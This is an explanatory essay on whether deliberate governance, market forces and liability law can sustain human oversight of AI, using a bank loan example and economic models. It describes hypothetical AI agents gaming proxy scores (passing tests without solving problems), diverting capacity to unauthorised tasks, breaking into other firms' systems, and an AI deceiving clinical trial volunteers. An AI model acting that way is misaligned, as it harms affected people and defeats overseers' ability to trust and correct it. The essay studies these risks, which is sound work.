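# Can deliberate governance and engineering sustain human oversight of AI?

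## What human oversight of AI means and what it would take to keep it

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means that people monitor an AI system and have the knowledge, authority and practical means to notice its failures and to change or stop what it does. These people, called overseers, may watch the system as it runs or review its outputs. Ethical guidelines and laws in many countries call for human oversight, and the European Union's AI Act requires it for high-risk systems. Researchers disagree about how well it works in practice and whether it can survive as AI systems grow more capable and take on more of the work. Economists have begun to ask how much correction markets could provide without an overseer.

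Suppose a bank uses AI to screen loan applications. The system reads each application, estimates how likely the applicant is to repay and recommends approval or refusal. It misreads a payslip and recommends refusing a nurse who can easily afford the loan. It may also have a deeper fault, such as recommending refusal more often for women than for men who are equally likely to repay. Anyone who opens the nurse's file can find the payslip error, but nobody can detect the pattern from a single file.

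### The definition and its conditions

In the summer of 2025, researchers in computing, psychology, philosophy and law met at Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany to work out what human oversight involves. The framework paper that followed, *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), defines it as work that people deliberately take on to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a particular job to a sufficiently low level. They monitor the system's operation and output, and intervene when professional judgment, established criteria or the law calls for it. Several people or organisations may share the work, and software may support it. On this definition, oversight is effective to the extent that it makes harm less likely or less severe.

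Oversight in this sense has to be set up deliberately. Someone must assign the job, train the person who does it and give that person a place in the organisation. A cashier who happens to hear about the nurse's refusal and tells a manager has done something useful, but the bank cannot count this as oversight.

The framework draws its conditions for success from Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, who argue that an overseer is effective if and only if four things are in place:

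- Causal power: the overseer can make a real difference to the system or its effects. A broken stop button, or an objection that everyone ignores by default, gives only a pseudo-option.
- Epistemic access: the overseer knows enough to recognise a risk and to pick an action that would reduce it.
- Self-control: the overseer can decide on that action and carry it out. Exhaustion takes this away, and so does a job so dull that any normal mind would wander.
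- Fitting intentions: the overseer wants to reduce the risk. A loan officer whose bonus depends on the number of files closed each day has a reason to want something else.

Sterz and colleagues add that causal power, epistemic access and self-control together make a person morally responsible. An officer who could not have seen the payslip error, or could not have overturned the refusal, is therefore not to blame for it. They do not specify how much of each condition is enough, because that depends on the setting.

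Gaube and colleagues turn these conditions into practical questions. For monitoring, they ask whether the relevant information is available and whether the overseer will notice it and interpret it correctly. At the bank, the payslip has to be on the officer's screen, and the officer has to spot the mismatch in the minutes allowed for each file and recognise it as a misreading, where another person might suspect fraud. For intervention, they ask whether the overseer can act and whether a workable action exists at that moment. They also warn that intervention carries its own risks. For example, an officer who overrides sound recommendations can leave the bank with worse decisions than the system would have made alone.

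### In, on and over the loop

Writers on AI often picture an automated process as a loop and describe a person's role by position. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, set the main positions side by side with the way each tends to fail. One of the failures they list is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output and to discount evidence against it. At the bank the positions would look like this:

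| Position | What the person does | At the bank | How it tends to fail |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| In the loop | Approves each decision before it takes effect | A loan officer signs off every approval and refusal | Automation bias; routine approval under pressure of volume |
| On the loop | Watches and intervenes on exceptions | The system sends out decisions itself; an officer follows alerts and can hold or reverse a decision | Fading attention; too many alerts |
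| Over the loop | Sets rules and reviews aggregate results | A risk committee decides which loans the system may handle and compares refusal rates every quarter | Late discovery of gradual change and of harm to individuals |

Terms for human oversight vary. The *Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework* from Singapore's data protection regulator (PDPC) treats "over the loop" and "on the loop" as the same thing. *AI and Human Oversight* (Kandikatla and Radeljić, 2025) uses "human in command" to mean that people keep ultimate authority over a system. Both documents tie the human's role to risk, so a bank might put an officer in the loop for mortgages and let the system handle small overdrafts under lighter supervision.

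Keeping "over" separate from "on" is useful because a review of totals catches failures that case-by-case checking misses. Darapaneni and colleagues demonstrate this with an invented log of 6,000 loan accounts managed by an agent, an AI system that carries out many steps towards a goal without approval of each one. They programmed the agent to treat an account more harshly when it guessed from the name that the holder was a woman. Among accounts with the same repayment risk, adverse actions were 6.0 percentage points more common where the agent had guessed "woman". The guesses were right 85% of the time, and 314 of the 902 wrongly labelled accounts also drew an adverse action. The reviewer in their scenario, who approves three hundred proposals a day one at a time, would have little chance of seeing this pattern. Because they planted the defect themselves, the exercise shows that the test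 can find such a pattern, but not how often real lenders have one.

Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, distinguish a person "in the loop" from a person "on the loop" by their causal roles. A person in the loop must contribute before the process can produce a decision. With a person on the loop, decisions go out by default, but that person can redirect them. Baum and Laux conclude that oversight proper belongs to the person on the loop, because someone who has to click "approve" before anything happens is part of the process and may never exercise judgment about it. One person can hold both roles, but the roles are in tension. Even if one rejects this vocabulary, a signature on every file does not prove that oversight took place. The EU's highest court faced a version of this problem in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It held that producing a credit score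 can itself amount to an automated decision, which Darapaneni and colleagues attribute to the lender's decisive reliance on the score.

A bank can check whether its officers really review an AI agent's proposals. Where approval is a formality, the agent is more autonomous than the written policy states, according to *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026). The paper lists signs of real review, including how long an officer takes over each approval and the share of proposals that officers edit or reject. A bank can also insert proposals that are materially wrong, with the resulting action blocked, and count how many the officers catch. Review also depends on what the officer sees. According to the survey *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a user who approves an agent's high-level plan cannot catch an error in the details of a later step.

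Practitioners interviewed for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) almost all agreed that a person in the loop is the current default, and many expected a move to "on the loop" as confidence grows. Coding agents are already well into that move. *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* (2026) found that 36% of the publicly shared agent setups it examined included a human approval step, mostly before actions that were destructive, financial, external or on live systems.

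### Oversight and control

*Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) separates "oversight" from "control", which people often use interchangeably, by purpose and timing. It defines control as operational, acting before or while the system runs to prevent failures. Oversight either takes place after the event or sets policy, and it aims to detect failures, repair them and create incentives to avoid the next one. For example, a programmed limit that stops the bank's system from approving any loan above €50,000 is control, while a monthly review of refused applications is oversight.

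The Dagstuhl definition is wider, since it counts an officer who halts a wrong decision in real time as an overseer. The two papers differ little in substance. Manheim and Homewood accept that oversight can prevent harm only if it can trigger some form of control, and stress that human control fails when harm occurs faster than a person can understand and react. For example, no one can supervise a car's fuel injection pulse by pulse. A bank has more time to correct mistakes, since it can withdraw a wrongful loan refusal the next day and can sometimes reverse a fraudulent payment.

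Oversight also differs from accountability, the duty to answer for the outcome. Darapaneni and colleagues argue that the lender remains accountable for the system's decisions even when an officer has approved each one. Otherwise the officer becomes what the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish called a "moral crumple zone", a person whose role is to absorb the blame.

### Deliberate governance and self-correction

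Deliberate governance means the rules, audits and deployment decisions that governments, companies or other bodies adopt to keep AI in check. It includes overseers, programmed limits and review committees, since people chose to create them. For the bank, it could mean a law against discrimination in lending, an audit (a check of the system against stated criteria, with a reported result), a decision to use the system only for small loans, and a technical design that logs every recommendation and lets officers override it.

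Self-correction happens when prices, competition, reputation and private lawsuits reduce harm without anyone being charged with overseeing the system. If the bank's AI turns away good customers, the bank loses the interest they would have paid, and a rival can lend to them. A newspaper story may drive others away, and a refused applicant may sue. Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, models an economy in which prices restrain misbehaving AI agents without any overseer, though less strongly when the misbehaviour adds to a risk that everyone shares. Such a risk is an externality, a cost that falls on people outside the transaction that caused it.

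The loan example shows why this feedback can be lopsided. The bank sees a bad loan in its accounts within months, but it never learns that the nurse it wrongly refused would have repaid, and that mistake harms the nurse more than the bank.

Liability and insurance fall between deliberate governance and self-correction, because they use private incentives but depend on law. An applicant who sues a bank over a biased AI system and an insurer who charges the bank more until it tests the system for bias are both acting out of self-interest. But legislators and courts decide what counts as a wrong, who has to prove it and which records the bank must hand over, and without those rules the insurer would have no claims to cover. Manheim and Homewood class liability as external oversight after the event, alongside government oversight and compliance reviews by third parties. Evidence that lawsuits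 changed a company's conduct therefore does not show that markets can correct themselves without public rules.

Some people scrutinise AI systems without being appointed to do so. *Challenges of Human Oversight*, the seminar report by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, summarises a talk in which Motahhare Eslami of Carnegie Mellon University described users who investigate and publicise the failures of algorithms, often ones that formal audits miss. Loan applicants who compare their refusals online would be doing the same. Their findings can contribute to a reputational scandal or a regulator's inquiry.

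### What it takes to keep oversight

The bank could satisfy every condition for effective oversight in the system's first year and fail most of them by the fifth. Officers who judged applications by hand for a decade retire, and their successors have never judged one without the system's recommendation. The number of applications grows tenfold while the number of officers stays the same. The system improves, so an officer may go weeks without seeing an error, and a manager who compares the officers' salaries with the errors they catch begins to doubt that they are needed. Sustaining oversight means keeping it working despite rising capability, rising volume, commercial pressure and the loss of human skill.

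Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that overseeing AI agents weakens the abilities that oversight requires. Agents produce intermediate steps faster than anyone can meaningfully review them, and users who face repeated approval requests stop paying close attention. People who hand over a task also get less practice at it, and newcomers may never learn it. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the underlying problem in 1983 as an irony of automation: the more a machine does, the less prepared its operator is for its failures. Mitchell and colleagues ran no experiments, and much of the evidence they cite on agents is early. They do not treat the decline as inevitable, and they propose deliberate pauses in the agent's work, rotation of overseers and practice to maintain professional skills.

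All of these remedies take money and time, so they are subject to commercial pressure. Gaube and colleagues point to productivity targets that reward staff for accepting AI outputs quickly. Rising capability creates a different difficulty. Sterz and colleagues observe that organisations often adopt an AI system because it should outperform human experts, then ask those same experts to catch its mistakes. Baum and Laux expect people overseeing fast agents to rely more on limits they set in advance and revise after inspecting the results, which is close to a position over the loop.

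Any arrangement for keeping AI in check therefore has to pass four tests:

1. Can overseers see the failure?
2. Can they act in time?
3. Do they have reason to act?
4. Does this last?

A rough calculation shows how quickly weaknesses in seeing or acting compound. Manheim and Homewood suggest multiplying the rates of coverage, detection and remediation. If the bank reviews 20% of refusals, its officers spot half of the wrongful ones, and the bank puts right 90% of those, then it corrects 9% of all wrongful refusals (0.2 × 0.5 × 0.9). Better-trained officers could at most double that figure while coverage stays at 20%.

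The same tests apply to self-correction, where customers, rivals, investors and litigants take the place of overseers. The nurse may never learn that a machine misread a payslip. A lawsuit may take years, and by then the nurse will have lost the house the loan was for. A rival bank has a reason to lend to the people this one refuses, unless it has bought the same system.

### The kinds of evidence

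No single study follows an AI system through all four tests, so the evidence comes from very different kinds of work. Economic models such as Pinter's show what would follow from stated assumptions about incentives, and their conclusions are only as reliable as those assumptions. Arguments about institutions, such as Mitchell and colleagues', can identify a mechanism without measuring its size. Experiments, which usually last hours or days, can measure how often people, or AI tools that assist them, catch planted errors. Workplace studies run longer but cover few people. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026), for example, is based on three months of research with tutors who reviewed conversations between students and an AI system.

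Field studies of auditors, mostly in industries other than AI, test whether paid checkers report what they find. The record of laws, lawsuits, insurers and customers shows what governments and markets have done, though it rarely shows what would have happened otherwise. Case reports can trace who noticed a failure and what fixed it, but they leave out failures that nobody noticed. Aviation, nuclear power and financial auditing offer decades of experience with the fourth test, on machines and organisations that changed far more slowly than AI does.

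## Economic models of whether markets correct unsafe AI

The argument for leaving correction to markets is that customers who get bad results from an AI system can demand compensation or move to a competitor, which gives the company a reason to fix the fault. Weil (2025), in *The Case for AI Liability*, accepts this for a system's own users but cautions that they may not notice the harm or may find it hard to switch. People harmed by a product they never bought can't take their business elsewhere, but they can sue.

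Lawsuits are also appealing when experts disagree about how dangerous AI is. Anyone writing a safety rule has to estimate the risk in advance, but a court waits until someone is injured and makes the company pay in proportion to the harm, whether or not anyone predicted it. The company, which knows its system better than a regulator does, chooses its own precautions and gains from finding new ones.

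Weil prefers strict liability, under which a company pays for the harm it causes no matter how careful it was. Under negligence, a company pays only if it failed to take reasonable care, and courts usually judge care narrowly. When an SUV hits a pedestrian, they ask whether the driver was drunk or texting, not whether the trip was worth the risk or whether a lighter car would have been enough. Weil expects courts to treat AI companies similarly, asking whether a company used established safety techniques but not whether it should have built the system at all.

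Customers' choices do little to protect people who aren't customers. Weil imagines a user who tells an agent to start a profitable internet business, which the agent does by stealing people's identities through phishing emails. The victims bought nothing from anyone involved, so their losses are an externality, and without a legal rule nobody who profits from the agent has to pay for them. Weil helped design a Rhode Island bill that would make the model's developer liable when the agent's conduct would be a legal wrong if a human did it, and neither the user nor any company that adapted the model intended or could have foreseen it. Economic models can help work out how far prices correct unsafe AI without legal rules, and at what size of harm lawsuits stop working.

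### Prices as a restraint on AI agents

Pinter's model leaves out lawsuits and dissatisfied customers to isolate the effect of prices. In the model, many small, identical firms each give an AI agent a fixed amount of computing capacity. The agent uses some of it for the firm's work, such as writing software, and may divert the rest to an unauthorised task that raises a "proxy score", a measure of apparent success. For example, a coding agent may pass a test without solving the problem behind it. The owner knows what the agent maximises but cannot enforce how it uses the capacity. After the agent divides the capacity, the owner hires workers to complement the part used for the firm's work.

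The agent maximises the sum of its proxy score and the profit that the firm can expect to keep. If it diverts anything, it stops at the point where one more unit of capacity would add equally to either:

m × Π′(a) = ψ / (b₀ + b)

The left side is the expected profit the agent gives up by diverting one more unit, and the right side is the resulting gain in its proxy score.

- a is the capacity used for the firm's work and b is the capacity diverted. Together they make up the total, A.
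- Π′(a) is the extra profit from one more unit of useful capacity at current wages and prices.
- m is the share of profit that the firm can expect to keep, given that a "common loss" may destroy part of everyone's income. If this happens with probability q and leaves a fraction ρ of income, then m = 1 − q + ρq.
- ψ is the weight of the proxy score in the agent's objective. A higher ψ means stronger misalignment.
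- b₀ governs how quickly the reward for further diversion declines.

The agent diverts nothing if the first diverted unit would raise the proxy score by less than it would lower expected profit. An agent can therefore have a misaligned objective without acting on it.

If all agents divert more, firms have less useful AI and want fewer workers at the old wage. The number of workers is fixed, so the wage falls until firms hire them all. Useful capacity is now scarce and the labour that goes with it is cheap, which raises Π′(a) and draws the agents back towards useful work. Pinter calls this price discipline. This correction is costly because output, wages and total profits are all lower while it operates. It also works only if the agent's objective includes the firm's profit.

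A second force works against it. Diverted capacity can harm other firms, as when agents break into another company's systems, so the probability of a common loss rises with total diversion X: q = 1 − e^(−ξX), where ξ is the sensitivity of the risk. A higher q lowers m and therefore the expected return on useful work. The proxy score does not fall, because the coding agent gets credit for passing a test even if the firm later loses its income. As total diversion rises, diversion therefore becomes more attractive. If the loss cut the proxy score in the same proportion as profit, this feedback would disappear.

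Together, the two forces can produce two stable outcomes in the same economy. Pinter gives an example in which a common loss destroys 99% of income and agents divert either about 3% or about 87% of capacity. The other figures below follow from the model's equations.

| | Low diversion | High diversion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Capacity diverted | 3% | 87% |
| Probability of a common loss (q) | 14% | 99% |
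| Share of profit the firm can expect to keep (m) | 86% | 2% |
| Extra profit from one more useful unit, Π′(a) | 0.20 | 1.02 |
| The same after the expected loss, m × Π′(a) | 0.18 | 0.02 |

Price discipline is strongest in the bad outcome, where one more unit of useful capacity is worth five times as much as in the good one, but it has no effect because the firm can expect to keep only 2% of the gain. The equations have a third solution, at 35%, but it is unstable because a small error in agents' expectations of one another grows until they reach one of the other two. The good outcome is also fragile, since raising the proxy weight ψ by about 18% eliminates it and leaves only the high-diversion outcome.

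### Investment and verification

When Pinter lets owners choose how much AI capacity to install, rather than taking the amount as given, they tend to install too much. Each owner treats wages and the risk of a common loss as fixed, since one firm barely affects them. But when all firms expand, wages and total diversion both rise. Higher wages weaken price discipline, and more diversion makes the loss more likely and useful work less rewarding. In one numerical example, owners install 1 unit of capacity where about 0.86 would be best for people.

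This result can reverse in an economy with two industries. If makers of consumer devices add AI capacity, devices become more plentiful relative to software. The price of software rises, and software agents put more of their capacity into useful work. In Pinter's example, a small charge on AI capacity in one industry raises human welfare, while the same charge in the other lowers it. A common charge on both helped in all 27 combinations of reward weights that Pinter tried, but the gain in the main example was small: a charge of 10% of the average marginal installation cost raised welfare by the equivalent of 0.047% of consumption. A government that wanted to charge each industry differently would need measurements that do not yet exist.

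Owners can also pay for verification, such as hidden tests that make it harder for an agent to get credit for code that does not work. Verification lowers ψ, and the agent diverts less. However, when all firms verify more, useful production grows and wages rise, which makes useful work less profitable and cancels part of the improvement. Owners would buy slightly too much verification if there were no common risk, but when there is one, more verification may or may not be worth its cost. Under the model's conditions, welfare rises if all firms together move a little of their spending from AI capacity to verification. No firm gains enough to do this alone, because most of the reduction in risk goes to others, and this gives a reason for deliberate governance.

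In practice, a few AI providers serve many firms, so Pinter also considers a provider large enough to steer many clients' agents. Such a provider has two opposing incentives, and either can be stronger. It has a reason to restrain diversion, because a common loss would hit all its clients, but it also has a reason to allow more, because useful AI raises the wages its clients pay.

To gauge real magnitudes, Pinter asked four AI models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, three times each, for estimates about a hypothetical population of 10,000 software firms over one year. Their central answers imply a single outcome, in which agents divert 1.0% to 6.6% of capacity and the probability of a common loss is 0.1% to 1.3%. The risk feedback adds at most 0.13 percentage points to diversion.

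These values are weak evidence about real agents because they are AI models' estimates, not measurements, and the twelve answers came from only four models, so they are not independent. Pinter points out that low diversion was largely an input, because the AI models had to estimate how much agents would divert without a common risk and the economic model only added the feedback. The risk is also larger than "low diversion" suggests. The highest of the central estimates implies a 1 in 75 chance of losing 18% of income within the year. In two of the 36 further scenarios that the AI models supplied, the probability of a common loss was about 68% and 83% respectively.

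### Competition and spending on safety

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a more familiar kind of failure. One company provides a language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it as a customer service chatbot. If the chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency's reputation suffers. The provider first decides how much to spend on making the model safer, then bargains with each agency over a fee. Each agency then decides how much further safety training to pay for before competing with the others for customers. More training makes accidents rarer, with diminishing returns.

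The agencies spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. An agency with fewer accidents has lower costs and takes business from its rivals. That extra business is a gain to the agency but not to the industry as a whole. In Tsoy's formulas, if there are five agencies whose services are halfway between unrelated and identical, a small cut in one agency's accident costs is worth 2.3 times as much to that agency as to the industry.

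The provider may spend too little on safety because its safety work benefits all the agencies, while it recovers only the part of that benefit it can win in bargaining over fees. The agencies would gain as a group from paying it to do more, but each negotiates alone. A legal minimum for the provider's safety spending can correct this, though the provider may leave the market if the minimum is too strict.

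Firms may provide more safety than would maximise industry profit and still provide too little. Tsoy's main measure of welfare leaves out the harm that accidents do to consumers, and the model excludes catastrophic risk. It does support market self-correction for the errors it covers, which are those that more training data can reduce and that cost the seller money.

Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, expects competition to have the opposite effect among frontier developers. The first company to release a much better model may win a large share of the market and easier access to capital, so spending time on safety gives rivals a chance to release first. In an invented example, two developers can each spend three more months on testing. If both do, each earns $10 billion. If only one does, it earns $3 billion and the other earns $14 billion. If neither does,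 accidents leave each with $6 billion. Each developer earns more by skipping the tests whatever the other does, so both skip them and earn $6 billion instead of $10 billion. Friedman quotes Elon Musk, the head of xAI, who described holding back on AI before concluding that "it's happening whether I do it or not".

The two accounts are compatible because competition pushes towards safety to the extent that the seller bears the losses from failure. Travel agencies compete on safety because they lose customers after their own accidents. Developers in a race gain customers by being early, and much of the harm from a serious accident would fall on other people.

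### The judgment-proof problem

Lawsuits are supposed to make the seller pay for the harm its product causes, but they cannot make a company pay more than it has. Suppose a hypothetical frontier developer is worth $800 billion, and its next model has a 1% chance of causing $5 trillion in harm. A $10 billion precaution would halve that chance. This would prevent $25 billion in expected harm but reduce the developer's expected liability by at most $4 billion, so the threat of lawsuits alone would not justify the expense to the developer.

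The precaution prevents an expected $25 billion in harm to society (0.5% of $5 trillion), so it is well worth taking. But the developer can lose at most its $800 billion, so the precaution saves it at most $4 billion (0.5% of $800 billion), and it does not take it. This would be true even if courts were perfectly accurate and every victim sued, because the developer is judgment-proof. Victims would bear the remaining $4.2 trillion of any catastrophe.

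Ramakrishnan argues in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* that negligence works better than strict liability in this situation. Under strict liability, a developer with less than $1 trillion has no financial reason to prefer a 1% risk of $1 trillion in damage to a 1% risk of $5 trillion, since it goes bankrupt either way. Under negligence, it may escape liability by showing that it took care. In the example above, if courts always excused the developer for taking the precaution, taking it would save the developer its whole expected loss of $8 billion (1% of $800 billion). That doubles the incentive but leaves it below $10 billion.

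Ramakrishnan's second reason to prefer negligence is that a developer cannot charge for all of a model's benefits. A model that finds software flaws helps people defend networks as well as attack them. If the developer must pay for every attack but earns little from the better defences, it may withhold a model that does more good than harm. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, replies that governments should subsidise such benefits, and that making developers pay for harm discourages a release only when its risks exceed its benefits. Ramakrishnan doubts that any government could target subsidies finely enough. Their dispute depends partly on the size of the uncharged benefits, which neither measures.

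Liability has side effects under either rule. A developer that investigates the dangers of its model may produce evidence for people who later sue it, which gives it a reason not to investigate. A developer that already faces a ruinous judgment may also take bigger risks, because it needs a large profit to survive and has little left to lose. Ramakrishnan, who in 2024 called tort law (the law of civil wrongs) the best way to regulate AI, now thinks the law must require frontier developers to investigate and reduce risks in advance, and must also empower independent parties to check that they do.

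### Proposals to redesign liability

Weil would make developers pay for catastrophes that nearly happened. In Weil's example, an AI system running a clinical trial cannot find enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives people into taking part. One hundred of them suffer $100,000 of harm each, or $10 million in total. The court also finds that using the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, which is an expected harm of $2 billion, so it awards each victim another $20 million in punitive damages. The developer can pay this amount but could not pay for the catastrophe itself.

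The idea could close the gap for the $800 billion developer. A court that charged it for the expected harm would demand $50 billion without the precaution and $25 billion with it. But the developer pays only if a near miss happens and reaches court. The chance of both has to be about one in four for the precaution to be worth $10 billion to the developer, since 0.24 × $25 billion plus the earlier $4 billion makes $10 billion. Weil concedes that the scheme works poorly if such warnings are unlikely. Current American law is another obstacle because it normally reserves punitive damages for malice or recklessness. Courts also dislike awards that are many times the compensation, and in the clinical trial the ratio is 200 to 1.

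A jury would also have to estimate the probability of a catastrophe that did not occur. Weil answers that any safety policy depends on such an estimate, and that a jury at least knows how one system failed. Weil would also require developers to carry insurance in proportion to their models' dangerous capabilities, so they would pay for risk from the first day of use.

Friedman would instead make the rest of the industry pay what the responsible developer cannot, much as American insurers pay into funds that cover a failed competitor's obligations. Each developer's share would depend on its riskiness, estimated from figures such as its computing power and AI revenue. Suppose the $800 billion developer's rivals could pay another $3.2 trillion. Halving the risk would then be worth up to $16 billion to them, so they would have good reason to inspect the developer, press it to take the precaution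 or even help pay for it.

Each rival would still prefer the others to bear the trouble and expense, much as Tsoy's travel agencies do with their provider. An AI catastrophe might also reduce the value of every AI company just when they had to pay. Friedman considers a different objection, that developers would become careless if others shared their losses, and suggests that rivals should pay only after the responsible developer has exhausted its own funds. The scheme also depends on courts finding developers liable, and rivals have little to fear if courts rarely do.

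Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, objects to relying on lawsuits at all when customers misuse a model. Victims of telephone fraud cannot sue the telephone company, and Ball thinks that a technology as general as AI deserves similar treatment. Lawsuits also tend to target the richest company involved, whichever one was most at fault, and only about half of the compensation reaches victims. Ball proposes a trade:

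1. A government commission licenses several private bodies to set safety standards.
2. A developer may choose one of these bodies, which audits it every year and certifies it if it meets the standards.
3. A certified developer is safe from tort claims over harm that its customers cause by misusing its models, unless it was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent.

Developers might all choose the most lenient certifying body. To prevent this, the commission could revoke a negligent body's licence, and every developer that body had certified would lose its protection from lawsuits. Careful developers would then avoid a body with careless clients. But the commission might hesitate to remove protection from half an industry because of one company's failure, and Ball calls revocation a blunt instrument meant for serious misconduct.

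Because the scheme is voluntary, the judgment-proof problem limits it too. If the catastrophe in the example came from customer misuse, protection from the resulting lawsuits would be worth at most $8 billion to the developer, which is not enough on its own to persuade it to join a scheme that required the $10 billion precaution. Protection from smaller lawsuits and the reputational value of a certificate might make up the difference. Ball thinks this reputational value may matter more than an ordinary fine, because companies in regulated industries will want AI suppliers they can trust.

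### What models can and cannot show

The judgment-proof problem requires only a harm larger than the company's wealth and owners who compare costs with expected losses. Pinter's two stable outcomes require much more, including a particular relation between risk and diversion and, in the published example, a loss of nearly all income. Pinter's model shows that prices can fail in this way, but the likelihood of such a failure is unknown.

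Small changes to a model's set-up can also reverse its result. In Tsoy's model, a minimum safety standard never reduces spending on safety. In an earlier model by Laufer and colleagues, which has one provider and one firm, a weak standard can backfire. Tsoy attributes the difference to how the earlier model treats costs, competition and bargaining. A government would need to find out which model fits its own market before relying on either result.

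All this work focuses mainly on whether companies and agents have a reason to act, the third of the four tests, and less on whether anyone can see the failure. Tsoy assumes perfect enforcement of safety standards, and the liability calculation depends on victims knowing who harmed them, which the nurse in the loan example may never find out. Pinter suggests measuring how much capacity real agents divert and how they respond to prices and to the reward rules that firms set. Until someone does, the models are more useful for identifying where self-correction could fail than for estimating how often it does.

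## Arguments about whether institutions can keep control of AI

Economic models mostly assume that courts find out who caused a harm and that regulators enforce the standards they set. Writers who ask whether institutions can keep doing this as AI spreads have relied more on history and reasoning than on measurement. Their answers conflict, so it matters which premises each argument depends on and what observation would count against it.

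### Slow adoption and ordinary controls

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, that people can keep control of AI without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. "Normal" does not mean unimportant, since they also count electricity and the internet as normal. Their argument has four main premises:

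- AI changes society when people use it, not when a laboratory invents it, and use spreads over decades. Factories took nearly 40 years to gain much from electricity because their owners had to redesign buildings and reorganise work.
- Adoption is slowest where mistakes are most dangerous. A tool from the company Epic for predicting sepsis did well in the company's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis.
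- In most important tasks, AI will not be much more capable than people who work with AI, so overseers will not face a vastly superior system.
- Companies have commercial reasons to keep AI under control, and regulation can fill the gaps.

Narayanan and Kapoor prefer audits, monitoring that calls in a person when a system behaves unexpectedly, automatic cut-offs, and limits on what each system can access. They do not want a person to approve every action, because they expect reviewers to approve actions without checking them, or systems that require approval to lose out to less safe competitors. They expect a growing share of human work to consist of specifying and supervising what AI does.

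Kapoor and Narayanan say their argument holds however fast AI methods improve, so faster progress in AI models does not by itself refute it. The progress of 2026 is more relevant to their claim that unreliability holds agents back. In May, Google announced that a team of agents had built an operating system for $916.92. Writing with three colleagues in the newsletter *AI as Normal Technology*, Kapoor and Narayanan objected that the instructions ran to thousands of lines and that Google had released neither the code nor the logs. They still accepted the project as further evidence that agents can work on some tasks for very long periods with little or no human help. In software, then, unreliability limits agents less than it did when Kapoor and Narayanan described the problem in 2025. The project is weaker evidence about hospitals and courts, where nobody can simply rerun a failed attempt.

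Narayanan and Kapoor have kept to their timescale. In a 2026 interview with Yascha Mounk, Narayanan still expected the main effects to take "decades, not months or years". In a July keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), he added that their framework holds unless there is a discontinuity, for example if AI begins to improve itself in a rapid cycle. An August essay listed in their *At a glance* offers early evidence from two case studies that agents cannot yet do open-ended AI research. Two case studies can't settle that question for long, and Narayanan's condition excludes a discontinuity, the scenario that worries many critics most.

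The journalist Derek Thompson pressed Kapoor and Narayanan on safety in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026). By their account, Thompson accepts that AI will affect jobs slowly but thinks its dangers may justify extraordinary measures, such as stopping companies from releasing some models. They reply that such measures would gain only a few months, because openly available models are not far behind the best ones. They acknowledge that slow adoption does not protect against misuse, since an attacker does not have to reorganise a company first. They propose building resilience, the capacity to withstand and recover from harm, through measures such as paying people to report software flaws and screening synthetic biology orders.

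This answer depends on governments being able to fund and coordinate such work, which Kapoor and Narayanan think the American federal government does badly. In May 2026 they were still waiting for concrete federal action on transparency and auditing, which people on both sides of the debate support. They have therefore shown only that ordinary governance could work if governments did it well.

The essay's evidence that companies have reason to be careful comes largely from self-driving cars. Waymo had the best safety record and led the market, while Uber sold its self-driving unit and Cruise was due to close. The essay attributes these outcomes partly to safety. However, the evidence covers only a few companies, and Cruise fell behind partly because it lost its licence. It therefore supports relying on markets backed by a regulator, but not on markets correcting themselves alone. The essay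 also treats social media as a case that went differently.

*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) responds to the worry that its view is almost a tautology by arguing that it still contradicts the superintelligence view. The paper's specific predictions are a better test. It predicts that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. A clear failure of either prediction would undermine its claim that overseers can keep up. Its claim that adoption will be slow would be weakened if hospitals and courts began to rely on complex new models within months of release.

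### When institutions no longer need people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that states and markets serve people partly because people put deliberate pressure on them by voting, striking and boycotting, and partly because they depend on people. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Companies need workers, and they need customers, who mostly get their money by working. Even a government that holds no elections risks losing the army's support if it mistreats soldiers' families.

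They argue that AI could remove this dependence without any sudden takeover. Companies and governments would replace people because AI is cheaper or better, and those that refused would fall behind. As these institutions came to need people's work less, they would also need their consent less. The closest existing example is the "rentier state", which gets its income from sources such as oil instead of taxes on its citizens, and so has less need to listen to them. People as a whole might lose influence even if each AI system did exactly what its owner asked.

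If this is right, self-correction weakens just as AI becomes more powerful. Customers can only punish a company by withholding money they have, and a strike puts little pressure on an employer if AI can do the strikers' jobs. Pinter's price discipline would weaken too, since it depends on the wages of people whom firms need alongside their AI.

The argument also implies that government intervention may not be enough. Suppose a government taxes AI companies and pays every citizen an income. Citizens can still buy things, but they now depend on the government for income, and it no longer depends on taxing their earnings. Kulveit and colleagues call this "shifting the burden" because solving the economic problem makes the political one harder. They also expect companies to get around laws that require human oversight when complying is expensive. A country that enforces such laws alone may fall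 behind countries that don't. They still support the laws, but mostly as temporary measures, and they say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

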